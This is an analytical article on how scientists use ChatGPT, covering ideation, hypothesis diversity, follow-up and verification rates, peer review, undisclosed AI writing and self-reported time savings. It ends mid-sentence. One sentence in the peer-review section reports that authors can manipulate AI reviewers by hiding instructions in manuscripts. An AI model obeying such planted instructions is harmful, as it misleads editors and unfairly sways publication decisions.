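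智东西 reports how the scientists and ChatGPT divided the work in ideation messages. A marine biologist who studies seagrass could send any of these invented requests:

- In about 35% of the messages, the scientist brings a specific question and asks for help with it. "Does seagrass recover more slowly where there are many sea urchins? How could I find out from my survey data?"
- In about 36%, the scientist asks ChatGPT to refine an existing idea. "I think urchins slow recovery by eating the young shoots. Where is this weak, and how can I make it more precise?"
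- In about 23%, the scientist asks ChatGPT to propose what to study. "I have ten years of seagrass surveys from one bay. What could I investigate with them?"

The remaining 6% or so fit none of these roles. Scientists supplied the question or idea in about 71% of ideation messages, three times as often as they asked ChatGPT for one.

Scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose ideas when they are exploring directions, but they mostly bring their own when they are developing a question. A marine biologist might ask for ten possible projects on Monday and return on Thursday to work out one of them in detail.

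Liao and colleagues' abstract gives no percentages for the two stages, but the overall figure of 23% limits them. For example, if scientists asked for proposals in half of their exploring messages and a tenth of their developing messages, exploring messages would make up about a third of all ideation messages. If exploring messages made up half or more, scientists could have asked for proposals in at most 46% of them.

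The 23% reflects how often scientists ask ChatGPT for proposals, not how many research ideas come from AI. The idea the biologist brings on Thursday may be one that ChatGPT proposed on Monday. If the biologist asks for proposals once and then spends nine messages refining the best one, only 10% of the messages ask for a proposal, although all ten concern an idea from ChatGPT. The biologist could also reject all ten proposals and go back to an old plan, and the request would still count towards the 23%.

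### Do AI ideas lead scientists to the same subjects?

Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, worries that using AI to come up with ideas may concentrate research on the same popular topics and leave new ones unexplored. 许 relays this comment from *Nature*. The concern is plausible because many thousands of scientists consult a few models that were trained on much the same literature, so a bias toward popular topics in one model could influence a whole field.

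In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, economists at Google, some scientists reported such a change, describing a tilt toward safer questions. But they also reported more insights that cross fields, which would widen the range of research. Both findings rest on scientists' impressions of their own work.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested AI's ideas more directly, by asking scientists to judge hypotheses that extended their own papers. They proceeded as follows:

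1. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023 in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.
2. A language model extracted from each paper the puzzle it addressed, the background to the puzzle, and the authors' own hypotheses.
3. The team gave only the puzzle and background to 26 other models, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.
4. The authors received five of these AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. They rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

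In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After the team removed careless answers, 5,259 of them remained, with 25,139 sets of ratings.

The 19 AI models that don't reason before answering tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models produced ideas about as varied as the human authors'. This is fairly reassuring for users of ChatGPT, whose recent models can reason before answering.

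Even the reasoning models seldom proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent, such as "urchins make no difference to seagrass". Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. This gap in what AI proposes affects few papers, but it matters because ruling out an effect can spare other laboratories the work of looking for it.

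But the models in this experiment received a puzzle that a scientist had already picked, so their task was closer to the 35% of ideation messages in which the scientist brings a question than to the 23% in which ChatGPT proposes one. A model could give varied answers to a puzzle about seagrass and still suggest coral bleaching to every marine biologist who asks for a topic. Bik is worried about the choice of topic, which Bao and colleagues did not test.

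Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue an AI hypothesis the more it resembled their own, even though they rated such hypotheses as less novel. The scientists also gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). So research could narrow even if AI offers a wide range of ideas, because scientists pick the safe ones. Bao and colleagues suggest this as one way to reconcile the variety they found in AI hypotheses with signs that the literature is narrowing.

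However, scientists may treat suggestions from colleagues the same way. Respondents rated only AI hypotheses and knew where they came from, so the experiment can't show whether AI makes scientists more cautious than they already were. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable, which looks like a reluctance to use AI's ideas at all. The ratings also measure only intentions, and a scientist who says they would pursue an idea may never find the time or money.

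The sample also differs from OpenAI's. Of the preprints, 68% were in biology and 20% in medicine, with no separate group for physics, mathematics or engineering. Each model made its suggestions in one round, whereas a scientist using ChatGPT can reject the first five and ask for more unusual ones.

### Can AI tell a good idea from a bad one?

Scientists often ask AI to evaluate questions they are developing, so its evaluations may influence their choices as much as its proposals do. Bao and colleagues had three models rate hypotheses that the scientists had also rated. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale.

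Models also rated AI's ideas as more novel. On a nine-point scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave them 7.30 and 6.20. If ChatGPT has a similar bias, a scientist who asks it to compare their own idea with one it proposed may get poor advice. The scientists in OpenAI's program used newer models, which may judge better, but it would take a similar test to find out.

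Bao and colleagues also show that better judgment is possible. They trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of the biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Do papers that use AI cover fewer topics?

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

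To compare the range of topics in papers that used AI and papers that didn't, the team represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area batches of papers covered. The median width was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. These papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They also clustered more heavily around particular problems.

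AI appears to benefit the scientists who use it. They published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. The gap may be partly because productive scientists adopt AI sooner, though users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers. If the benefit is real, scientists have good reason to keep using AI even if it narrows their field.

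We can learn little from these results about asking ChatGPT for ideas, because most of the AI they cover is older. Common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognizing patterns in images. Large language models are also common, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the latest generative AI preliminary. Its results so far match the earlier pattern.

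Their method would also miss most ideation. If a biologist gets an idea from ChatGPT and tests it with an ordinary experiment, the abstract probably won't mention AI, so the paper will be counted as not using it. The narrowing probably has a different cause too. Hao and colleagues found that AI research is concentrated where data are plentiful, almost regardless of how topical the subject is. Training a neural network takes thousands of examples, but a chatbot can suggest a study of a species that nobody has ever counted.

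The AI papers could also cover a narrow range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. They would reduce its breadth only if scientists dropped other work to write them, and because they make up 0.75% of all papers, the effect so far would be small.

Bao and colleagues looked for changes across whole fields by analyzing 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025, whether or not the papers mentioned AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the typical subject matter of both fields shifted faster, and the range of topics in medicine widened briefly and then narrowed. This approach can detect the influence of scientists who use AI without saying so. But it also picks up everything else that changed after 2022, including the decline of Covid-19 research, which could easily alter the range of topics in medicine.

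*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, links AI adoption to higher novelty and more citations, both soon after publication and in the long run. It measures novelty in two ways, by new combinations and by new objects of study. The benefits depend on how scientists adopt AI, and research that adapts it to a particular field scores high on new objects and citations. Like Hao and colleagues' work, the paper relies on publication records, so it can't detect private conversations with a chatbot about what to study.

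Individual papers can become more novel while the field as a whole covers a narrower range. Suppose that 50 laboratories each apply a new kind of neural network to the same collection of protein structures. Every paper could combine a method and a problem that nobody had combined before, but all 50 would still be about the same proteins.

There is decent evidence that scientists who use AI as a research method concentrate on subjects with plenty of data, but only weak evidence that asking a chatbot for ideas has the same effect. A proper test would start with scientists who hadn't yet chosen a topic, and compare the topics chosen by those with and without access to ChatGPT.

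OpenAI's message counts can't show who comes up with the research ideas, since they end before anyone runs an experiment. A scientist may discard nine proposals, rework the tenth with two colleagues over several months, and no longer know whose idea it was by the time the paper appears. In comments to *Nature* that appear in 许's article, Liao calls AI's effect on how scientists come up with ideas an important open question. Nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers, or how much wider influence they have.

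## How often do scientists check or correct the answers?

On average, scientists in the program ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after 31.8% of their requests, according to EconoTimes. This follow-up rate leaves out any checking they do outside the conversation, so they may check answers far more often.

### The seven-day rule

The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take a request for help with a scientific task.
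2. Find the scientist's next message on a scientific task in the same conversation, within seven days.
3. If that message asks for clarification, checking or revision, count the request as having a follow-up.
4. Work out the share of such requests for each scientist, then average the shares over all scientists.

Suppose that a glaciologist sends these seven messages in one conversation:

| Message | Day | What the glaciologist asks for | How it counts |
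|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A script that measures a glacier's area in satellite images | Request, with a follow-up |
| 2 | 1 | A correction, because the script mistakes shaded ice for rock | Follow-up to message 1 |
| 3 | 1 | A recipe for lentil soup | Ignored |
| 4 | 2 | A chart of the area in each year | Request, with a follow-up |
| 5 | 2 | An explanation of why 2019 is missing | Follow-up to message 4 |
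| 6 | 3 | A paragraph describing the trend | Request, without a follow-up |
| 7 | 15 | A shorter version of the paragraph | Too late to count |

Two of the three requests have a follow-up, so the glaciologist's rate is 67%. If every message about science counted as a request, including the corrections, the rate would be two in six, or 33%. 智东西 describes the published rates as shares of initial requests, which fits the first way of counting better.

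The rule misses some follow-ups. If the glaciologist had asked for the chart first and complained about the script afterwards, the complaint wouldn't count as a follow-up to the script, because only the next message counts. A complaint in a new conversation doesn't count either. One round of corrections also affects the rate as much as ten rounds do.

The count can also be too high, because a classifier could label a request for new work, such as "Now do the same for the glacier next door," as a revision.

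### Writing draws the most follow-ups

Scientists follow up on 38% of requests about writing and communication, more than for any other activity. 智东西 reports a rate of 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory.

All three rates are above the overall average, so the average rate for the other activities must be below it. If writing makes up 27% of requests, and software and analysis together make up 20%, the average rate for the other activities would be about 28%. This is approximate, since OpenAI may have weighted scientists differently in the two calculations. But reading is the largest of these other activities, so its rate is probably below 30%.

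Correction rates don't show that ChatGPT is worst at writing. Scientists can easily spot a clumsy sentence and ask for another version in a few seconds, and many revisions are a matter of taste. A wrong p-value looks just like a right one, so a scientist may have no reason to ask about it.

The rate for software may instead be low because Codex can run code and fix errors before the scientist sees them. In an ordinary chat, the scientist runs the code, gets an error message and pastes it back, which counts as a follow-up. The more software work scientists give to Codex, the fewer follow-ups they should need, even if the first draft of the code is no better.

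### Requests that take more expertise

Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up more often on requests that require more scientific expertise. They compared requests within the same kind of task, because the expertise required and the follow-up rate both vary by task. In the example below, the last column uses the published rates for writing and analysis, and everything else is invented.

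| | Less expertise | More expertise | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 37% of 80 requests | 42% of 20 requests | 38% |
| Analysis | 30% of 20 requests | 35% of 80 requests | 34% |
| Both together | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36% |

Within each activity, scientists follow up five percentage points more often on requests that take more expertise. The gap almost disappears when the activities are combined, because most of the easy requests are about writing, where scientists often follow up anyway.

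Liao and colleagues don't explain in their abstract how they measured expertise or how large the difference was. They probably used a classifier to rate each request by how much knowledge a competent answer would require, much as OpenAI did in its January report. If so, the rating depends on the request, not on who sent it, so even a Nobel laureate's request to check commas would be rated as needing little expertise.

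I can see at least four explanations for the pattern, and they have quite different implications:

- Scientists check more carefully when a mistake would be hard to spot or costly.
- ChatGPT makes more mistakes on hard requests, so there is more to correct.
- Hard requests are difficult to state fully in one message, so scientists add what they left out.
- The scientists who send hard requests follow up more on everything.

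OpenAI could test the last one by comparing easy and hard requests from the same scientist. To tell the first two apart, it would need to know which answers were wrong.

Even if the first explanation is right, a scientist may lack the expertise a request calls for. A biologist who asks for an unfamiliar statistical method may be asking because nobody in the laboratory knows it. Asking ChatGPT to explain the result would count as a follow-up, but it is a much weaker check than having a statistician review the result.

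### The same rate can hide different habits

Two scientists can follow up equally often but end up with different numbers of errors in their work. For example, each might send 100 requests and follow up on 32 of them, 12 times because they changed their minds and 20 times because they noticed a faulty answer. If the first scientist got 20 faulty answers, they caught all of them. If the second got 40, they missed half and used those 20 in their work.

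A low rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the answers are good, that scientists trust them without checking them, or that scientists correct them themselves. A scientist could rewrite half of a draft in a word processor without sending a follow-up.

On OpenAI's web page, Liao and colleagues present these results under the heading "Scientists stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". That seems fair for the requests with a follow-up. For the other two-thirds or so, we don't know whether the scientist checked the answer, because their next message was about something else, came too late to count or never came.

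### How researchers check AI-written code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked researchers who program what they do outside the chat. They ran the survey in July and August 2025, and nearly all the researchers were in the United States. Those who used AI for programming each described one recent task, how they used the tool, and how they decided whether its output was acceptable. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% of these AI users.

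The team received 527 accounts, of which 506 were clear enough to analyze. All three authors labeled a shared sample by hand and reached an agreement of 0.70, on a measure that works like kappa. The first author then labeled most of the rest. An account could mention several kinds of check:

| How the researcher checked the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
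| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 2.0% |
| Did the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

Only one of these checks, asking the AI to explain, has to happen in the conversation, and it appears in 14 accounts. The others would affect OpenAI's follow-up rate only if the researcher found a problem and went back to the AI about it. So for code, the follow-up rate is closer to a record of checks that found a problem than of all checks. I expect the same is true when a chemist tries a suggested reaction at the bench or a physicist looks up a citation.

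Running code shows whether it crashes, but code that runs without errors can still give wrong results. For example, a script that merges two tables of soil samples might drop every site whose name is spelled differently in each table, and the researcher could get a clean-looking result with a third of the data missing. Some respondents guarded against such errors, for example by first running the code on two small data files they had made with an obvious answer.

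How much scientists checked depended on the task. In 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, they mentioned only running the code, which makes some sense when the aim is to get rid of an error message. In mathematical or scientific computing, only 7 of 59 accounts mentioned no other check. For plots, just over half of the researchers looked at the picture, and one wrote of such requests, "I probably accept it immediately". A plot can look right and still show the wrong data, but a glance is enough if the request was only for thicker lines.

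Automated tests and review by colleagues were rarer in these accounts than in the respondents' ordinary work. In the same survey, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically, and 33.6% said they regularly used code review. The gap doesn't prove that AI makes people careless, because each account covers a single task, often a few lines of code, and a colleague may review the whole program months later. O'Brien and colleagues also counted a vague "I tested it" as running the code, so some automated tests may have been misclassified.

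More worryingly, respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had almost no relation to how many kinds of check they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). So a researcher who feels sure about judging AI code has not necessarily checked it more thoroughly. Experienced programmers didn't report more kinds of check than beginners either, but they trusted themselves more than the AI. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves.

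These short descriptions are from memory, and people leave things out. "Ran the code" could mean a ten-second check or an afternoon of testing. The sample is also probably younger than OpenAI's, since 40.5% were student research assistants and only 16.6% were faculty. The tools have changed too since the summer of 2025, when only seven of the 506 respondents named the coding agent Claude Code as their main tool. Today's agents often write and run tests by themselves, so automated testing is probably more common now. But if an agent misunderstands what the scientist wants, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

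### The most common complaint

In OpenAI's survey, 114 of 251 respondents (45.4%) named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, the most common one reported. This is better evidence that many scientists check the answers than the follow-up rate is, since people who accept every answer would have little reason to mention it.

Scientists may complain about the time they spend checking answers even when the answers are right. Suppose ChatGPT summarizes five papers for a biologist in a minute, and the biologist then spends 40 minutes comparing the summary with the papers and finds no mistakes. The biologist has good reason to complain, but sends no follow-up. A more accurate model would save the biologist time only if the biologist trusted it enough to stop checking, or if it made checking easier, for instance by pointing to the exact passage behind each claim.

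The 45.4% also doesn't measure how long checking takes, since respondents could name it as a difficulty whether it took them ten minutes a week or a whole day. البيان notes that checking reduces the time saved, so an estimate of AI's benefit that ignores it would be too high. In a separate question about what limits their research in general, 25.5% chose difficulty validating or reproducing results, EconoTimes reports, but that figure includes work unrelated to AI.

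The other 54.6% are harder to interpret. Some may have quick ways to check answers, such as running a script on data they know well. Others may use ChatGPT mainly to polish text, which they can check by reading it. Some may hardly check at all, and they would look the same in both the survey and the message data as people who get excellent answers.

Scientists could also use AI to check work, including their own. Zhicheng Lin, who studies science at Yonsei University in South Korea, told *Nature* it was surprising how much scientists used AI to speed up research and develop ideas rather than to improve the accuracy of results, according to البيان. This fits the 506 accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected a year earlier. In nine of them, a researcher used AI to check existing code, for example by having it write tests.

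## What does the report show about peer review and undisclosed AI writing?

The report shows fairly little about peer review or undisclosed AI writing. More than a quarter of the 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts. "Science at the Frontier" presents this as a finding about peer review, in which a journal asks independent experts to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. But scientists also evaluate manuscripts for other reasons, and journals' rules on AI in peer review don't apply to those other uses. The study also shows that scientists often get ChatGPT's help with writing, but not how many of them disclose it in their papers.

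### Whose manuscript is it?

A volcanologist might paste a manuscript into ChatGPT and ask, "What are the three weakest points in this argument?" The request would be the same whether the manuscript was a paper that a journal had sent for review, a colleague's draft or the volcanologist's own work. Uploading a paper under review may break the journal's rules. Sharing a colleague's draft is a matter between the two of them, though the colleague may object. Checking one's own paper this way before submitting it is sensible.

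A classifier could tell these cases apart only if the text gave a clue, such as a journal's instructions to reviewers. Neither 许 nor البيان mentions any attempt to separate them, and Liao and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention manuscript evaluation. The scientists' own papers are probably the most common case, since people revise their own work many times and usually review someone else's only once or twice.

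Mislabeled messages could inflate the figure, as with the 68% for ideation, and the two articles don't give the minimum number of messages a scientist had to send to be counted. If the minimum was one, mislabeling one message in 1,000 as manuscript evaluation would wrongly count about 27% of scientists with an average number of messages, already more than a quarter. If it was three, the same error rate would wrongly count only about 0.4% of them.

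### Why journals restrict AI in peer review

One reason is confidentiality. A manuscript under review contains unpublished results, and a rival who saw them could rush out a similar paper. *How is AI used in peer review?*, an article from UKSG, a British association of librarians and publishers, notes that reviewers usually have to keep manuscripts strictly confidential. A reviewer who uploads one to a chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot without the authors' consent.

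According to IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, most publishers forbid reviewers to upload any part of a submitted manuscript to consumer AI tools, or to use such tools to evaluate it. OpenAI's default of not training on members' data doesn't change that. Members of the first round could perhaps argue that their special workspace isn't a consumer tool, but that would be harder to argue for the new round's ChatGPT Plus accounts, which anyone can buy.

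The other main reason is responsibility. An editor chooses a reviewer for their expertise and expects them to take responsibility for the report. If the reviewer passes on ChatGPT's opinion, the editor gets a judgment from a system that can't be held responsible for it, under the name of an expert who may not have read the paper. An author who appeals a rejection would then be arguing with someone who can't explain it.

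Publishers have different rules on AI in peer review. DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (March 2025) reported that Elsevier had banned generative AI in peer review, while Wiley and Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. The American Institute of Physics was cautiously testing AI tools as a supplement to human reviewers. Individual rules may have changed since, but Elisabeth Bik, the research-integrity consultant, told *Nature* in late 2026 that many journals still restrict or ban AI use in peer review. According to 许, Bik found it somewhat worrying that researchers use it anyway.

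So even if the volcanologist was reviewing for a journal, asking ChatGPT about the manuscript wouldn't necessarily break a rule. It would depend on the journal, what the volcanologist uploaded and whether they told the editor, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show any of these.

### Are AI reviews worse than human ones?

The case for a ban would be stronger if AI gave bad advice about papers, but recent evidence on this is mixed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct. They compared the AI with well-paid experts whose reviews editors and authors had judged unusually good.

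The report also describes two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences in the models, their instructions and the quality of the human reviewers could all help explain the conflict.

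AI reviews can be better on average and still have faults that matter a great deal to some authors. King and Worthington list several from earlier research, including invented sources, excessive leniency, failure to reward novelty, and bias toward authors from famous institutions. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, for example by hiding instructions to the AI in the manuscript. If thousands of reviewers rely on the same few models, one such trick could work at many journals.

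Better AI reviews would weaken the objection about quality but would not solve the confidentiality problem. A publisher can protect confidentiality by running the AI itself. The publisher Frontiers has launched its own AI platform for reviewers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. The conference supplied these reviews itself, so reviewers did not have to upload anything in secret.

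### How many reviewers use AI?

OpenAI's figure looks low next to a 2025 survey by Frontiers, in which more than half of respondents said they had used AI while reviewing. The survey covered roughly 1,600 academics in 111 countries, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, which summarizes an article in *Nature*. The Frontiers survey is more useful here than OpenAI's because its sample isn't limited to people who applied for free access to ChatGPT. But Frontiers also has an interest in the subject, since it offers reviewers its own AI platform.

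The survey result covers any AI tool and, as Briefly words it, any use during a review. A reviewer who once had a chatbot fix the grammar of a report would count the same as one who has a chatbot write every report. Nearly a quarter of respondents also said they had increased their use over the past year. *How scientists are using AI in 2026* (Margolis, 2026) describes this as a 24% increase in use, which is a different claim, because total use may hardly change if a quarter of reviewers each use AI slightly more.

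UKSG's article describes a survey of reviewers in the physical sciences. Their most common use of AI was editing for grammar and flow, but 13% said they uploaded entire manuscripts to a chatbot to summarize or digest them. IOP Publishing reports the same order of uses, probably from the same survey, and stresses that a review edited by AI is very different from one that AI generated for someone who never read the paper.

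Other researchers have looked for AI writing in the reviews themselves. Digital Scholarship's *Is ChatGPT corrupting peer review?* (2024) cites an estimate, based on adjectives that chatbots use unusually often, that chatbots had substantially modified up to 17% of peer-review reports. UKSG's article notes that these reports came from AI conferences, where reviewers probably took up chatbots early. The method couldn't show whether a chatbot had written a review from scratch or only polished it.

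| Source | Whom or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 许, on OpenAI's study | 1,819 scientists in the program | Using ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts | Over 25% |
| Briefly, on the Frontiers survey | About 1,600 academics | Having used any AI while reviewing | Over 50% |
| UKSG | Reviewers in the physical sciences | Uploading whole manuscripts to a chatbot | 13% |
| Digital Scholarship | Reports for AI conferences | Substantial changes by a chatbot | Up to 17% |

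These measures miss different uses of AI. If a reviewer asks ChatGPT to find the flaws in a paper and then writes the report alone, the wording will give no sign of AI, but OpenAI's classifier could count the request. If a reviewer writes a report alone and asks ChatGPT to polish it, the classifier would probably label the request as writing. OpenAI's figure may therefore leave out polishing, the most common use of AI in peer review, though it also includes evaluations unrelated to journals.

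Peer review could explain much of the figure, depending on how many reviewers use ChatGPT to evaluate papers. As a rough estimate, if members of the program review six papers a year on average, at random times, about 43% of them would receive at least one during the 34 days of the study. If half of these reviewers asked ChatGPT to evaluate the paper, they would make up about 21% of all members, which is most of the published figure. If only 13% did, they would make up about 6%.

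Six reviews a year is a guess, and students whom members invited into the program surely do fewer. Half is probably also too high, because people who have used AI for a review don't necessarily use it for every review, or to evaluate the paper. But members are keener on AI than most scientists, which could raise the figure. I wouldn't conclude from this that a quarter of scientists have ChatGPT do their reviewing, or that hardly any do.

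### Who declares AI help with writing?

The rules for authors are generally looser than those for reviewers. In December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT's release, the cancer journal *Oncoscience* published a paper that named the chatbot as its lead author. Most scientific publishers soon announced that they wouldn't accept AI as a co-author. But leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, now let scientists use language models to help write papers, as *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers* (2025) explains. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for authors, because they can decide whether to share their own unpublished work.

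Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that there is a huge gap between how much scientists use AI for writing and how often they acknowledge it. Porsdam Mann said most journals allow AI writing if authors declare it, but few authors do. 许 and البيان both report the remark, but neither gives a figure for how many papers include a declaration.

OpenAI's study provides some evidence for the first half of the remark, since EconoTimes reports that writing and communication make up 26.9% of the average scientist's messages. But the study provides no evidence on whether scientists declare their AI use, and some of those messages will be about talks or letters that need no declaration. Margolis reports that 70% of academics in a survey said they use AI for writing papers. That is more direct evidence of use, but it also doesn't show whether they declared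 it.

Another way to estimate use is to look for traces of AI in the papers. Kusumegi (2025) applied a detection algorithm to abstracts in three large preprint collections, including 221,000 preprints in biology and 676,000 in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The algorithm needs samples of human and AI writing for comparison. Kusumegi used abstracts from before 2023 as the human sample and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite them to create the AI sample.

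The principle is easiest to see with a single word and invented numbers. Suppose that "crucial" appears in 2% of the human abstracts and 10% of the rewritten ones. If it appears in 4% of new abstracts, that is what we would expect if AI had rewritten a quarter of them:

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

A real detector uses many words, so no single word can decide the result. But scientists may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary from reading, which would make the estimate too high, or delete the obvious words, which would make it too low. Newer models also write differently from GPT-3.5. Margolis cites a 2024 analysis that found signs of AI in 6.3% of mathematics papers and 17.5% of computer science papers. The 70% figure comes from a later survey and counts people who use AI for any of their papers, so the difference between it and the 2024 figures doesn't measure how much AI use goes undisclosed.

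Researchers would have to estimate AI use in a set of papers and count the declarations in those same papers to test Porsdam Mann's claim properly. The claim is plausible even without such a test, because authors have little to gain from declaring AI use and may fear that referees will think less of their work. Some omissions may also be innocent, since the author who fills in the journal's form may not know that a co-author used ChatGPT on the discussion section.

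A more basic objection is that journals often don't require scientists to declare language editing. Under such a policy, a chemist can have ChatGPT correct the grammar of a finished paper and not mention it without breaking any rules. Such cases could make up much of the apparent gap, especially among scientists who don't write in their first language. A detector would have trouble distinguishing these papers from ones that AI drafted, because both can contain the same telltale words.

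The boundary isn't always clear to the author either. If ChatGPT changes "these results suggest that the catalyst is stable" to "these results show that the catalyst is stable", the sentence is smoother but makes a stronger claim. An author who accepts 200 edits at once may miss this one and honestly describe them all as language editing.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to measure the gap because it knows who the members are and may combine their usage records with public data. It could use a classifier to separate requests to edit a paper from requests to draft one, wait for members' next papers to appear, and report what share of those who often asked for drafts declared any AI help. Matching messages to the right paper without reading them would be hard, and scientists who accepted free access to ChatGPT may not want OpenAI checking their declarations, even if it published only totals.

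## How much time do scientists say they save, and can the estimates be trusted?

Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimate that AI cuts the time their research tasks take by almost half. They probably save time, especially on software, but the size of the saving is doubtful. Nobody timed them, and in the best-known experiment on this question, programmers who thought AI had made them faster were slower when they used it.

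OpenAI asked scientists, in substance, how much longer the same amount of work at the same quality would take without AI. The answer is the ratio of time without AI to time with it. EconoTimes reports that the ratio averaged 1.9 across eight research activities. According to 智东西, it was highest for research software, at 2.83, and lowest for research management, at 1.35. 许 reports a ratio of about 2 for ideation.

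A ratio r converts to a share of time saved like this:

time saved = 1 − 1/r

| Activity | Time ratio | Time saved | A 10-hour job now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research software | 2.83 | 65% | 3.5 hours |
| Ideation | about 2 | about 50% | 5 hours |
| Average of all eight | 1.9 | 47% | 5.3 hours |
| Research management | 1.35 | 26% | 7.4 hours |

If 1.9 is a simple average, the other five activities, which include reading, writing and analysis, must average about 1.8, a time saving of 44%. Ratios also make the largest savings look bigger than they are. Going from 1.35 to 1.9 saves another 21% of the original time, while the larger increase from 1.9 to 2.83 saves only another 17%.

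### What does the 1.9 cover?

EconoTimes doesn't say whether the eight activities count equally in the average. OpenAI could have weighted them by hours, since 智东西 reproduces a chart that shows, for each activity, the estimated ratio and the share of time in which respondents use AI.

The weighting affects the estimated saving. If an engineer has 10 hours of programming and 10 hours of administration, speedups of 2.83 and 1.35 reduce them to 3.5 and 7.4 hours. The 20 hours become 10.9, a saving of 45%. The simple average of the two speedups is 2.09, which suggests a saving of 52% because it ignores that administration takes up most of the remaining time.

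Averaging over people causes the same problem. If one chemist reports a ratio of 3 and another a ratio of 1, the average is 2, which implies they save half their time. But the first saves 67% and the second nothing, an average of 33%. Extreme answers make the problem worse, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If one of 251 respondents answered 50 for software instead of 1, that activity's average would rise by 0.2. So unless OpenAI corrected for this, 47% is more than the average respondent's saving, even if every answer was accurate.

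It is also unclear whether the ratio applies to all work in an activity or only to the part done with AI. EconoTimes, relaying OpenAI's announcement, says that participants estimated how long "their work" would have taken without AI, which could mean either. The two readings give very different results for a scientist who works 40 hours a week and uses AI in 10 of them:

- If the 1.9 covers all 40 hours, the same week would take 76 hours without AI.
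- If it covers only the 10 hours with AI, those would take 19, and the week would take 49.

In the second case, the ratio for the whole week is about 1.2, and the saving is 18%. This reading is much more plausible and fits better with Google's survey, in which scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours per week (Codreanu et al.).

Even on the narrower reading, "the same work" can include work that a scientist would never have done by hand. A geologist might have Codex build an interactive map of 4,000 boreholes in an hour. Building it by hand could take three eight-hour days, which gives a ratio of 24, but without Codex the geologist would have drawn a rough chart in half an hour instead. The map may well be useful, but the geologist has not gained three days for other work.

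The estimates also depend on whether respondents remembered to include the time they spent checking ChatGPT's work. If an analysis that would take 10 hours without ChatGPT takes 5 hours with it, plus 2 hours to verify, the ratio of time without ChatGPT to time with it is 1.4, but someone who forgets the verification will answer 2. Some respondents must have had checking in mind, since it was the difficulty they named most often.

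### People are bad at judging their own speed

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are poor judges of their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are even worse. Enthusiasts are probably well represented among the survey's 251 respondents, who all volunteered.

There is good experimental evidence for the first half of Glynn's objection. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

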